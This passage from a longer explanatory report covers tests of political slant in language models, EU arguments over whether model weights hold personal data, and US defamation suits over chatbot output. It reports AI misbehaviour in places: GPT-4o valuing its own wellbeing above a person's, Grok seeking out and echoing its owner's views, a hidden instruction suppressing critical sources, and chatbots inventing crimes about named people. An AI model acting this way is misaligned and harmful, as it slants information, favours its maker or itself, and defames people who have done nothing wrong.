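Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, took a less direct approach. They gave models pairs of outcomes, asked which they would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions, usually ten times, with the options in both orders. Then they looked for a set of values that would best explain all the choices:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

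Here μ is the average value of an outcome, σ is how much the outcome's value varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If the two averages are equal, the probability is 50%.

To compare people, they used outcomes in which someone gains a number of healthy years of life, N, and fitted a curve for each person:

value = a ln N + b

Two such curves give an exchange rate, which is how many years for one person are worth as much to the model as one year for another. If a is the same for both people, the rate is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a). If b₁ − b₂ = 0.5, one year for the first person is worth about 1.6 years for the second when a = 1, and about 12 years when a = 0.2. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a small preference between two people if the model barely responds to the number of years.

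By this method, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues also describe some models as "anti-aligned with specific individuals". They chart rates for named people but don't test whether those rates follow party affiliation. The rates would count as political slant only if they did.

The main criticism is that the question format creates the preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes a test that asked GPT-4o whose citizens' lives it valued more, using pairs of the 11 countries from the original experiment. GPT-4o ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale. The test compared countries, not individuals, but the same objection applies to both.

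Mazeika and colleagues have a partial answer. They found that a model with no preference often picks "A" every time, whichever outcome carries that label. Averaging over both orders turns this into a 50–50 split, so this kind of indifference doesn't look like a preference. They also point out that a model may deny a preference when asked outright and still show one across thousands of choices. The denial could simply be a polite answer it learned in later training.

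Both sides may be right about what they measured. Someone who doesn't care whether they get tea or coffee might still break the tie with tea every time they have to choose, but that doesn't mean they'd give up ten coffees for one tea. Mazeika has since said that the exchange rates move much closer to 1 when models reason before choosing, which also suggests that the large rates reflect snap answers.

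Newer models choose consistently when forced to, but often express no fixed preference when given that option. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted values to the forced choices of seven models. These values predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, but the paper reports a gap between the models' preferences and their behaviour. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models for their preferences and also allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends", which they gave between 48.2% and 100% of the time. A forced choice between two senators is therefore weak evidence of slant unless the same preference shows up in an ordinary task.

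### Votes on real proposals

Models can be compared with real parties by having them vote on parliamentary motions. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) had models vote for or against 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. The models were given only the action each motion proposed, without the arguments for it. Most of the models were small and several years old, and the most capable was GPT-4o-mini. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with right-wing conservative and far-right ones.

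However, a model can agree with a party simply because both tend to vote yes, rather than because they share an ideology. A model that voted for a random 90% of motions would agree 74% of the time with a party that supports 80% of motions, but only 42% of the time with a party that supports 40%. If left-wing parties supported more motions in a given parliament, this model would look left-wing even though its votes didn't depend on what the motions proposed.

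The second part of the study avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself. Chen and colleagues credited every motion to each party in turn and measured the change in support:

index = (share supported with the party's name − share supported with no name) × 100%

If a model backs 600 of 1,000 motions when no party is named and 540 when the same motions are credited to a conservative party, the index is −6%. Naming right-wing conservative and far-right parties lowered support in most models, and the effect was strong for GPT-4o-mini in all three countries. Increases in support were smaller and followed ideology less closely. Mistral-7B became less supportive when motions were credited to nearly any Norwegian party, so a party name can also have an effect unrelated to left and right.

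This is the closest any of these studies comes to the name-swap test, and it is good evidence that party names affect the models' votes. Whether the effect is slant depends on the third premise. A short motion to "review the asylum procedure" could mean very different things coming from a green party and a far-right one, so a human legislator would also want to know who wrote it. One check would be to compare vague motions with ones whose effect is completely clear from the text. If the index were just as negative for the clear motions, the label would probably not be helping the model interpret them.

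Tests using real votes have given different results. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire of 75 policy questions, and their answers agreed more with left-wing parties than with right-wing ones. It then put 48 real referendum questions to nine leading models, and the questionnaire result did not predict their votes. Two of the models voted no on 83 to 94% of the referendums, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals, which looks more like resistance to change than a left-right position. Chen and colleagues used different models and different ballots, so it isn't clear which accounts for the different result.

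A model's prediction of a vote can be checked against the actual vote. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well models predicted the votes of members of the European Parliament. The models were more accurate for left-leaning and centrist groups than for other groups, although they did better on the far right than on the far left. Uneven errors like these can harm the politicians concerned even if the model does not favor any of them. The errors may be uneven only because the training text explains some groups' positions better than others'.

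### The makers' own tests

Companies have also begun to publish tests of even-handedness. In October 2025, OpenAI described one with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each question had versions ranging from liberal to conservative in tone. Graders looked for responses that gave the model's own political opinions, covered one side more fully, escalated the user's political language, dismissed the user's viewpoint or refused without good reason. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses showed any sign of bias.

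A month later, Anthropic tested models on 1,350 pairs of prompts, with the two requests in each pair written from opposing political sides. A Claude model graded whether both requests got equally good help. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed on 95% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 97%, Grok 4 on 96%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%.

These tests are closer to ordinary use than forced-choice tests are. But they focus on political topics more than on politicians, and a model could argue both sides of gun control equally well while describing one party's senators more warmly. They also treat symmetry as the baseline, which Buyl and colleagues would question. And a company that designs its own test decides which differences count as slant, although outsiders can rerun a published test on other models with a different grader.

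### Grok and Elon Musk

Three episodes in 2025 involving Grok and its owner, Elon Musk, show why a model's final answer often isn't enough to tell where a slant came from. In February, users found that Grok's hidden instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added this instruction without approval, and the company removed it. The slant in this case came from the instruction, regardless of any slant in the model's weights.

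In July, the programmer Simon Willison asked the new Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Before answering, Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts on it. Willison found nothing in Grok's instructions telling it to do this. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said in order to match it.

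If that is right, Grok found Musk's opinion by searching, but its tendency to look for it came from the weights, which linked Grok to xAI and xAI to Musk. Retraining the model on more balanced articles about the conflict might have had no effect. xAI instead changed the instructions to tell Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company, which can stop the behaviour without removing the link from the weights.

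In November, Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and could beat Mike Tyson in a fight. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to provoke such answers. The replies alone can't confirm that, but someone could test it by asking the same questions about other billionaires, then running the same model with search turned off and without the instructions used on X. If the model still favored Musk, the weights would be the most likely source. Even then, "political slant" would be an odd label, since the praise seems to depend more on who owns the company than on anyone's politics. Taking Musk's side on a war is a much clearer case of political slant.

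### Training text, later training or deployment

Grok's answers, like any slanted answers, could have come from at least three places. The original training text may be more favourable to one side. The maker's later chatbot training may add a preference, by accident or on purpose, as the conservative activist Robby Starbuck has alleged of Google. The settings of the finished product, such as its instructions and search results, may also push the answers in one direction.

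Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the slant comes from the training text. They found that larger models had more similar preferences and suggest that this is because companies train on overlapping data. But they tested only chatbots, and companies also use similar methods in later training, which could explain the similarity too. Rozado compared chatbots with six base models, which have had no chatbot training, and found that the base models also leaned left, but less strongly. He points out that base models often write incoherent text, which could hide a stronger lean.

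The most direct comparison so far concerns countries. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested seven open models, each in a base version and a chatbot version. They described incidents to the models, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. They kept only the 31 scenarios where the models usually named different countries in answer to the two questions, as they should if they have a real preference.

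The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was roughly neutral about China, but the chatbot version favoured it at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven model families, later training moved the model in the direction expected from its maker's home region, with Western models becoming less favourable to China and most Chinese models becoming more favourable. Six out of seven isn't statistically significant by a simple count, though, and only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. When Qwen wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, its choices were split almost evenly.

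The Qwen result is good evidence that later training can introduce a preference that the same test doesn't find in the base model. Bladon and Bent can't rule out that the base models had preferences that multiple-choice questions didn't reveal. They also can't say which part of later training caused the effect, or whether Alibaba intended it.

To test a deployment setting, they also told the Qwen chatbot to answer as neutrally as possible, which shrank its preference for China by 56% on one question and 36% on the other, measured in log-odds. So an instruction can hide much of a slant without removing it. An instruction could also add slant to a model that has none.

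Most of the other evidence doesn't distinguish between the three explanations. Buyl and colleagues compared finished models from different companies, which differ in both training text and later training. Their comparison of languages is a little more informative. When one model describes the same politician differently in Arabic and English, the weights are the same, so the language must have drawn out different associations. Those could come from the text in each language or from later training in it. Rozado included two models that developers had deliberately trained, one to be left-wing and the other right-wing, and both mostly behaved as intended. This shows that later training can create a political slant, but not that it did so in commercial chatbots. Chen and colleagues found an effect of party labels in the models they tested, but didn't show where it came from.

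Researchers would need both the base and chatbot versions of an open model to separate the explanations for politicians. They could run the name-swap test on each version, crediting speeches to dozens of matched pairs of senators, and then repeat it on the chatbot with different instructions and with search turned on. Only the companies could do this for the leading commercial models, because outsiders can't get the base versions.

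## Whether a model's weights contain personal data

If a chatbot describes someone unfairly or falsely, that person may want to see what the model has learned about them, or have it corrected or deleted. In the European Union, the right to demand this depends partly on whether the model's weights contain personal data.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to almost anything an organisation does with personal data, including storing it and passing it on. If weights contain personal data, a hospital that keeps a copy of an open model needs a legal basis for doing so, and so does a website that offers the model for download. People could ask either of them for access to their data, or demand that they correct or erase it. If weights contain none, the law still covers the training text and whatever users type in and get back, but not storing or sharing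 the model itself.

These rights have limits in either case. The right to erasure doesn't apply where keeping the data is necessary for freedom of expression and information, so a member of the European Parliament couldn't use it to remove an accurate account of their votes.

### The legal test

Under the GDPR, personal data is "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A natural person is a living human being, as opposed to a company. It must be possible to work out who the information is about, but the information doesn't have to be private or even true. Barack Obama's birthplace is personal data, and so is the false claim that he was born in Kenya.

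The information doesn't need to include a name either. A person is identifiable if someone could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, time and available technology. The number on a library card is personal data for anyone who can look it up in the library's database. But the EU Court of Justice held in 2016 that a means of identification doesn't count if the law prohibits it or it takes disproportionate time, money and labour.

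### The Hamburg regulator's argument

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection regulator applied this test to language models and concluded that their weights contain no personal data. The argument in the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* runs roughly as follows:

1. Models store fragments, not texts. A tokenizer splits "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", " Mü" and "ller", and the weights record only how such fragments relate to one another.
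2. These relationships have no targeted link to any individual. In earlier cases, the Court of Justice had dealt with things like IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, which all serve to point to a particular person or their property. That "ller" often follows " Mü" is a fact about German, not about a woman called Mia Müller.
3. Getting training data back out of a model takes disproportionate effort. It requires expertise, and also access to the training data to check that the output isn't a coincidence. Bypassing a developer's safeguards may even break German law.
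4. So the weights hold no personal data, and people's rights apply only to the inputs and outputs of the finished product. The training itself must still comply with the law.

The argument about effort is a fallback, because the difficulty of identifying a person matters only if something in the weights relates to one.

On this view, someone who finds a false statement about themselves in a company's chatbot can demand that the company correct the output, but has no claim on the model. A company can also lawfully use a model that someone else trained unlawfully. Denmark's regulator had taken a similar position in 2023, when it compared a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregate results.

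### The European Data Protection Board's answer

Ireland's regulator then asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, for a common position. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the general rule that Hamburg had proposed. It accepts that weights are mathematical objects and not records, but holds that personal data may remain "absorbed" in them and that information can relate to a person even in encoded form. Regulators therefore have to examine each model. They should treat it as anonymous only if, using reasonable means, both of these are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

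- someone extracts that person's data directly from the model
- someone obtains it by querying the model, whether or not they meant to

An output filter can help keep a model from revealing personal data in response to queries, but it can't stop someone who has the weights from extracting that data. The Board expects stricter testing for a model that anyone can download than for one that only a company's employees can use. If a model resists all the well-known attacks, that is evidence only about those attacks. A company that claims its model is anonymous has to document that claim. If a regulator can't confirm the claim, the regulator can find the company in breach of its duty to demonstrate compliance.

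A general-purpose chatbot would almost certainly fail this test if it were read literally. The chatbot's model can give Obama's birthplace, spouse and party in answer to a simple question, and the test makes no exception for famous people or public facts. The Board doesn't draw this conclusion about any particular product, though, and its opinion guides regulators but doesn't bind the courts.

The two positions also differ on unlawful training. Suppose a developer trains a model on posts from a medical forum without a legal basis. If the model retains personal data, the Board thinks the unlawful training may, depending on the case, make the developer's later use of the model unlawful too. Another company that wants to use the model should first appropriately check how the developer trained it. The unlawful training stops mattering for the model's later use only if the model is anonymous.

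### Fragments can still add up to a phone number

Breaking text into fragments is weak evidence that the text is gone. An ordinary document file stores a name as a series of numbers, one for each letter, and uses the same numbers in thousands of other words. The file still contains the name because a computer can turn the numbers back into it.

The Hamburg paper already addresses a version of this reply by pointing out that the right key restores an encrypted file completely, whereas no key can restore a whole training set from a model. That is true, but recovering one person's phone number would not require restoring the whole training set. Similarly, a company that shredded 99% of its customer files would still hold personal data in the rest.

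The paper also focuses on relationships between tokens, which leaves out much of what a model does. The fragment "ller" identifies nobody by itself, but the model doesn't process it in isolation. Recall experiments by Geva and colleagues suggest that the early layers combine the parts of a name and add information about the person at the name's last token.

The memorisation results from Subramani and colleagues show that exact strings can survive this process. Pythia-6.9b reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly and the smallest model 2.7%, but the rates varied a lot by type (the item counts follow from the published percentages):

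| Type | Items | Smallest model | Pythia-6.9b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email addresses | 214 | 2.3% | 19.6% |
| IP addresses | 127 | 4.7% | 14.2% |
| US phone numbers | 61 | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| US phone numbers with country code | 81 | 1.2% | 4.9% |

The two rates for phone numbers in the larger model come from only six successes. Some of the email addresses may also have been guesses, since many companies build addresses from an employee's name, and that name could appear just before the address in the text. Ten random digits are much harder to guess, so even a few exact phone numbers are good evidence of memorisation. The study doesn't measure how often models retain other facts, such as someone's employer or illness.

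A German court has since decided a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, largely won a case against OpenAI in the Munich Regional Court. The case concerned nine well-known German songs whose lyrics ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts and only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole. The court found that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It concluded that the weights contained the lyrics, and that this counted as making a copy.

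This undermines the idea that numbers in a model can't legally contain a text, but the analogy with personal data is limited. Famous lyrics appear on many websites, while a private person's address may appear on only one. A model could also give a correct birthplace by coincidence, which a match of several lines of lyrics can rule out. Copyright protects the wording of a work, whereas data protection covers a fact about a person in any wording, so a model could hold personal data without having memorised a single sentence. The Munich court was also a court of first instance, and a week earlier the High Court in London had reached a different result about the image generator Stable Diffusion. It held that the model's weights were not an infringing copy because they didn't store the training images.

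### Is there a link to a particular person?

The claim that weights have no targeted link to individuals is partly a claim about how models work, and as a general rule it is hard to reconcile with the evidence on entity cells. For example, Yona and colleagues found a neuron that affects recall about Obama but not about Trump. The Hamburg paper counts IP addresses as personal data because their function is to make a targeted association, and the Obama neuron appears to have much the same function inside the model.

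The paper cites Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge experiment as evidence that nobody can adjust specific parts of a model without putting the whole model at risk. But the experiment depended on a feature specific to that bridge, so it also suggests that models can have quite specific representations of individual things.

Finding a neuron for one president is weak evidence about private people, because researchers looked for such neurons only among popular names and no model has enough neurons for everyone. A defender of the Hamburg view could accept that a few hundred famous people are exceptions and still hold that the weights contain no personal data about anyone else.

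However, weights can hold information about someone without a dedicated neuron. Pythia reproduced about 42 email addresses, and nobody has suggested that it had a neuron for each owner. The law doesn't require one either. In its 2017 ruling on exam answers, which the Hamburg paper relies on, the Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if it is linked to them by its content, purpose or effect. If a model tends to complete a person's name with their phone number, the number seems to relate to them by its content alone.

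The Hamburg argument is most convincing for people with common names. If a model's training data mentions hundreds of women called Mia Müller, its associations with the name may mix facts about many of them and describe none of them. Ruschemeier (2025) also notes in *Generative AI and data protection* that the person in the training data isn't necessarily the person a user thinks the output is about. But unlike Hamburg, she considers storing a model to be processing personal data unless the developer has anonymised the data in it. She argues that anonymisation can't be assumed for popular language models because they keep producing identifying information.

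### How much effort does it take?

The Hamburg regulator's argument is stronger on the effort needed to extract a stranger's phone number. Subramani and colleagues gave Pythia up to 80 tokens of the text that came before each piece of personal data. Someone who already has that text probably has the phone number too. With only ten tokens, the model's answers had an average similarity of 0.34 to the correct ones, on a scale where 1 is an exact match.

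The Hamburg paper also discusses a 2023 experiment in which researchers extracted training data with only $200 worth of queries. It argues that this figure leaves out the researchers' expertise, their time and the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text, so most users couldn't do the same.

Getting personal data about public figures out of a model doesn't require an attack. *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), an analysis by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, gives the example of Donald Trump's birthday. Common models answer 14 June 1946 when asked when he was born, and Donald Trump when asked who was born on that date. Checking an output doesn't always require the training data either, since people know their own phone numbers, for example. The developer usually has the training data, and the legal test covers the developer's means as well as those of outsiders.

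The effort needed to retrieve personal data can also fall after a model's release. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that later fine-tuning can make personal details retrievable again after a model has largely stopped giving them in reply to direct questions. A regulator that tests only the released version could therefore underestimate the risk, especially for open models that anyone can modify.

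### Personal data for whom?

VISCHER takes a position between Hamburg's and the view that every language model is full of personal data. The firm argues that a model contains only the data it has memorised, mostly because the data came up often in training, and that even this is personal data only for users who have reason to prompt the model for it. On this view, a model contains no personal data about Trump for a company that uses it to sort invoices and has no reason to ask about him, but it does for a journalist who regularly asks about politicians.

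In September 2025, the Court of Justice confirmed a similar principle in *EDPS v SRB*, a case about a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, had invited the bank's shareholders and creditors to comment. It passed their comments to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each name, and kept the means of matching codes to people. The court held that an opinion relates to the person who expresses it, but that coded data is personal data for a recipient only if the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. The agency still had to tell the commenters that Deloitte would receive their comments, because the agency itself could identify who wrote them.

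The ruling may help a cloud company that stores a model for a customer and never runs it, although the case wasn't about AI. It is much less useful to a chatbot company, because Deloitte lacked the means to match the codes to names, whereas anyone who can run a model can type in a name, and the answer usually repeats the name of the person it describes.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing this relative approach into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that can't itself identify the person, even if the organisation might later pass it to someone who can. That could have freed many websites that only host models from these duties.

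The member states didn't accept the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that they had agreed their position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that this position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymised data, such as the coded comments in the bank case. The Council still has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament. Even the Commission's version would hardly have helped OpenAI, which can't plausibly claim to have no means of identifying the people ChatGPT names.

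### Asking to see the data

A case that Ireland's regulator closed in May 2025 shows how little an access request may reveal about a model. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), a person asked OpenAI in June 2023 for a copy of all their personal data that the company had used in training, and later complained to the Dutch regulator.

OpenAI eventually explained that its training data isn't organised by person and has no index like a search engine's. The company could search for a verified identifier, such as an email address, but this wouldn't find every mention of someone. It searched for the complainant's address and found nothing. It also promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training. When the complainant didn't reply to the regulator's final letter, the regulator treated the matter as resolved.

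The record describes a search of the training data but no examination of the weights. If weights contain personal data, a complete answer would have to cover them too, and no one currently knows how to list everything a model has learned about a person. That difficulty may not be a defence. The Decoder reports that the EDPB's task force on ChatGPT warned OpenAI that it couldn't use technical impossibility to excuse a failure to comply.

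### The wrong date of birth

In April 2024, the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of an unnamed public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT had gotten wrong. The group's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure. He had asked OpenAI to stop giving the wrong date and to disclose what data it held and where it came from. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block data in responses to certain prompts.

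If Hamburg is right that the weights contain no personal data, only the output matters, and a block that reliably keeps the wrong date out of ChatGPT's answers is enough. If the weights do contain the wrong date, a block leaves inaccurate personal data in place. This is noyb's argument, since the GDPR also applies to data that a company doesn't share.

But a model can give a wrong birthday without its weights containing that date. VISCHER compares this to a program that makes up names and birthdays at random. The output may be personal data if it happens to name a real person, even though the program stores nothing about them. One test would be to ask the model for Schrems's birthday hundreds of times, in different wordings and with web search turned off. If it nearly always gave the same wrong date, the weights would probably link that date to his name. If the dates varied widely, the model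 would more likely be guessing, and there would be no particular date to erase.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI's ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI can now block specific personal details about a public figure while leaving other information available. OpenAI also uses web search to handle correction requests, so that the model can draw on up-to-date public sources. Neither method necessarily changes the model's weights.

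The complaint has moved slowly. According to the timeline in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, an attempt at conciliation failed in Austria, and the case then went to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European establishment. A complaint-handling unit there took it over in January 2025. In autumn 2026, about two years and five months after filing, noyb's overview of its cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed it as pending.

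### The invented murders

The second complaint concerns a private person, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked ChatGPT who he was. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) reproduces the answer, which described him as the father of two boys, aged 7 and 10, who had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. The answer also described him as serving the maximum sentence of 21 years for murdering them and attempting to murder his third son.

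None of this had happened, and Holmen had never been accused of a crime. But he comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and noyb says the age gap in the story was close to the real one. He complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply. In March 2025, noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate results about him. It also asked the regulator to temporarily restrict the use of his data and suggested a fine.

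It is unclear what caused the answer. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that noyb published only a screenshot. Holmen had asked about his brother and other things earlier in the same chat, and those messages could have influenced the reply. noyb says ChatGPT's memory of previous chats was off and the answer could be reproduced from other accounts, but it hasn't published evidence of this. The Decoder couldn't reproduce the answer with ChatGPT or four other chatbots, and noyb found no newspaper report linking Holmen's name to a murder.

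The failure to reproduce the answer is only weak evidence against noyb's account. Chatbots give different answers to the same question, and OpenAI had meanwhile updated ChatGPT to search the web for people. noyb itself says the chatbot no longer calls Holmen a murderer.

The true details are more relevant to what the weights contain. They might have come from the weights, which would mean the model had retained facts about a private family. They might also have come from the earlier messages or from lucky guesses, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and having three sons isn't very unusual. OpenAI could test this by asking the original model about Holmen and many other Norwegian names, without search or the earlier messages. If the model mentioned Trondheim and three sons much more often for Holmen than for the others, the weights would be the likely source.

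Holmen's complaint doesn't depend entirely on whether the weights contain personal data, because Hamburg and the EDPB both accept that the law covers outputs. But the requested remedy is harder to justify if the story was a guess, since there may be no stored accusation to remove. To make the model accurate about Holmen, OpenAI might have to train it on correct information about a man who had never been in the public eye. Training it to decline questions about him would intrude less on his privacy.

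The regulators haven't decided any of this yet. In its complaint, noyb argued that Norway could handle the case because OpenAI makes the relevant decisions in the United States. The Irish regulator had nevertheless become the lead authority by June 2025. In November 2026, 20 months after filing the complaint, noyb still listed the case as pending.

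## Defamation by a model and what its maker knew

Arve Hjalmar Holmen took his complaint about the invented murders to a data protection regulator. An American in his position would be more likely to sue for defamation, the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. US courts developed the rules for newspapers and broadcasters, where there is usually a reporter who wrote the statement and an editor who can testify about what they believed at the time. Nobody at Google or OpenAI writes a chatbot's reply, and usually nobody there reads it before the user does.

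### What someone has to prove

The details vary by state. In Delaware, as the judge Meghan Adams explained in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a claim has five elements:

1. The statement is defamatory.
2. The defendant published it to a third party.
3. It refers to the plaintiff, the person suing.
4. The third party would understand its defamatory meaning.
5. It caused an injury.

The plaintiff must also show that the defendant was at fault. According to Daily Journal's *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights*, a private person must prove negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care, while a public figure must prove actual malice.

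If a chatbot falsely writes that a named man is serving a life sentence for murder, there is little to argue about on the first and third elements of defamation, and the difficulties are with the others.

A defamation claim over a model's reply depends partly on whether a reasonable reader would take the reply as fact. Obvious parody isn't defamatory because readers don't take it as fact, and AI companies argue that their warnings about mistakes have a similar effect. *Can AI Defame?*, from the law firm Crowell, lists this among the likely defences, since standard guidance is to check a model's output before relying on it. But a general warning doesn't identify which sentences are wrong. The companies also offer these products as a way to find things out, which makes it harder to argue that nobody should believe the replies.

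Publication is harder to prove against an AI company than against a newspaper. It only requires that someone other than the subject received the statement, and a newspaper's circulation is normally enough to prove that. A chatbot's reply appears on one user's screen, and the next person to ask may get a different one. If a man looks himself up and is the only one to see the accusation, it hasn't been published. The company may have logs that show who else saw it, but he can't see them before he sues.

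Fault is the hardest element, because courts look for a state of mind in people, not in a program. Adams notes that a plaintiff suing an institution must ultimately prove the state of mind of the people there who were responsible for the publication. Those are usually the reporter and the editor for an article, but for a model they might be the engineers who trained it, the team that handles complaints or the lawyer who opened a warning letter.

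AI companies may also lack a defence that websites rely on. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most liability for what other people post. *Can AI Libel You?*, by Volokh and Bambauer, discusses why this protection doesn't cover text that a company's own AI generates.

### Why a senator has to prove more

Actual malice means publishing a statement while knowing it is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Despite the name, it doesn't require ill will, and a company's dislike of a senator wouldn't be enough to establish it.

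The rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 Supreme Court case. L. B. Sullivan, a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, had sued over a civil rights advertisement that contained several small errors, such as naming the wrong song that students had sung at a protest. A jury awarded him $500,000, but the Supreme Court overturned the award. It reasoned that mistakes are inevitable in free debate, and that if critics of officials faced ruinous damages for honest errors, they would also keep quiet about things that were true.

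The Court later extended the rule to other public figures. In 1974 it explained that public figures can usually answer a false statement through the media, and that most of them chose public life. Neither is generally true of private people, so the states may let them recover damages by proving negligence.

In 1968 the Court held that a publisher is reckless only if it actually had serious doubts about the truth of what it published. Failing to investigate as a careful person would is not enough. The plaintiff must prove recklessness with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

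Some politicians and judges want to abolish the rule, but it is still in force. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that the Supreme Court had turned down the lawyer Alan Dershowitz's appeal against CNN, which he had hoped would overturn the rule.

The reasons for the rule only partly apply to chatbots. Fear of lawsuits could make a company block every unflattering answer about politicians, including the true ones, which is close to what worried the Court in 1964. But a politician can't easily answer an accusation that appears to one user at a time, because she may never hear of it.

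### The rulings so far

Judges have reached different results in the three best-known cases, but they were also answering different questions.

| Case | Stage | Question for the judge | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia, May 2025 | After the exchange of evidence | Is there enough evidence for a trial? | OpenAI won |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware, July 2026 | Before it | Is it possible that the plaintiff could win? | The case continues |
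| Keene v. Google, federal court in Illinois, September 2026 | Before it | Is the claim plausible as written? | Part of the case continues |

#### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts radio programmes about gun rights. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group that both men had ties to. ChatGPT falsely replied that the suit accused Walters of embezzling from the foundation. Walters sued for defamation and lost. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's reasons, which covered meaning, fault and damages.

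The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's reply as fact. Riehl had seen ChatGPT make things up before and had read its warnings. He also knew that the lawsuit was filed after the model's training data ended, and he established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* adds that the output contained warnings and contradictions.

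Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would invent things. The court replied that this would make the company liable for every error, however careful it had been, which is strict liability and not negligence. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. The court also treated him as a public figure and found no actual malice. OpenAI's expert had testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry, and Walters offered no evidence to rebut this.

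Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. As the ABA Journal reported, he couldn't get punitive damages either, because he hadn't asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction.

This was a very weak test case because the only known reader didn't believe the accusation and OpenAI had no warning about it before it appeared. The ruling is also from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other judges. Goldman, a law professor who thought the suit should never have been filed, still says the reasoning could have wider effects in two ways. If warnings are enough to defeat a claim, hardly anyone could win one. And if courts judge a company's care by industry standards, the largest companies will set their own standard.

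#### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had generated the false claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled that August, and Meta took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. Neither side disclosed whether Meta had paid him. A settlement creates no precedent, so the case did not resolve the legal questions.

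Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 over 22 outputs from its AI products, dated between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Among other things, they falsely stated that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had been convicted of assault in 2001 and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google doesn't contend that any of these statements are true. Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters that Google accused Starbuck of deliberately misusing its tools to produce the statements and said he hadn't named anyone who was misled.

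On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case. At this stage, a Delaware judge must accept the complaint's factual allegations as true, draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and ask only whether success is possible. Adams did not decide whether the outputs reached the public or whether Google is liable. Adams also didn't have to decide whether an AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed, for this motion only, that it can.

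Google relied heavily on Walters. Adams replied that the Georgia court had ruled after reviewing evidence about what the reader knew and which warnings he saw. Starbuck's complaint didn't include Google's warnings, and Adams had no evidence of which ones users had seen. Delaware law also doesn't require the recipient to have believed the statement.

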